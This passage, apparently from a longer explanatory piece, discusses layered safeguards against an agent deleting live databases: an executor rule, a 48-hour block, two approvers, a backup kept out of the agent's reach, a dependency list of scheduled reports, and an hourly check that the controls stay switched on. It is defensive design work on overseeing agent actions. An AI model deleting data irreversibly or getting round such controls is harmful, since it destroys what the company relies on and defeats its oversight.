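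The executor's rule and the 48-hour block still share a weakness, because both rely on some program using the database. If a tax report reads "customers-v1" only in December, a deletion in June would pass the rule and nothing would fail during the block. The two approvers would be the company's only safeguard against that error, although NASA's standard calls for three. A backup kept for 13 months where the agent cannot reach it would add a second. The third could be a list of every scheduled report and the databases it needs, which the executor would check before any deletion.

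The company also has to monitor these safeguards. An administrator could turn off the executor's rule or the 48-hour block with one command, perhaps to clear a backlog, and forget to turn it back on. An hourly check could confirm that both are on. If either is off, or the check does not report, the executor should refuse to delete any live database until someone fixes the problem.
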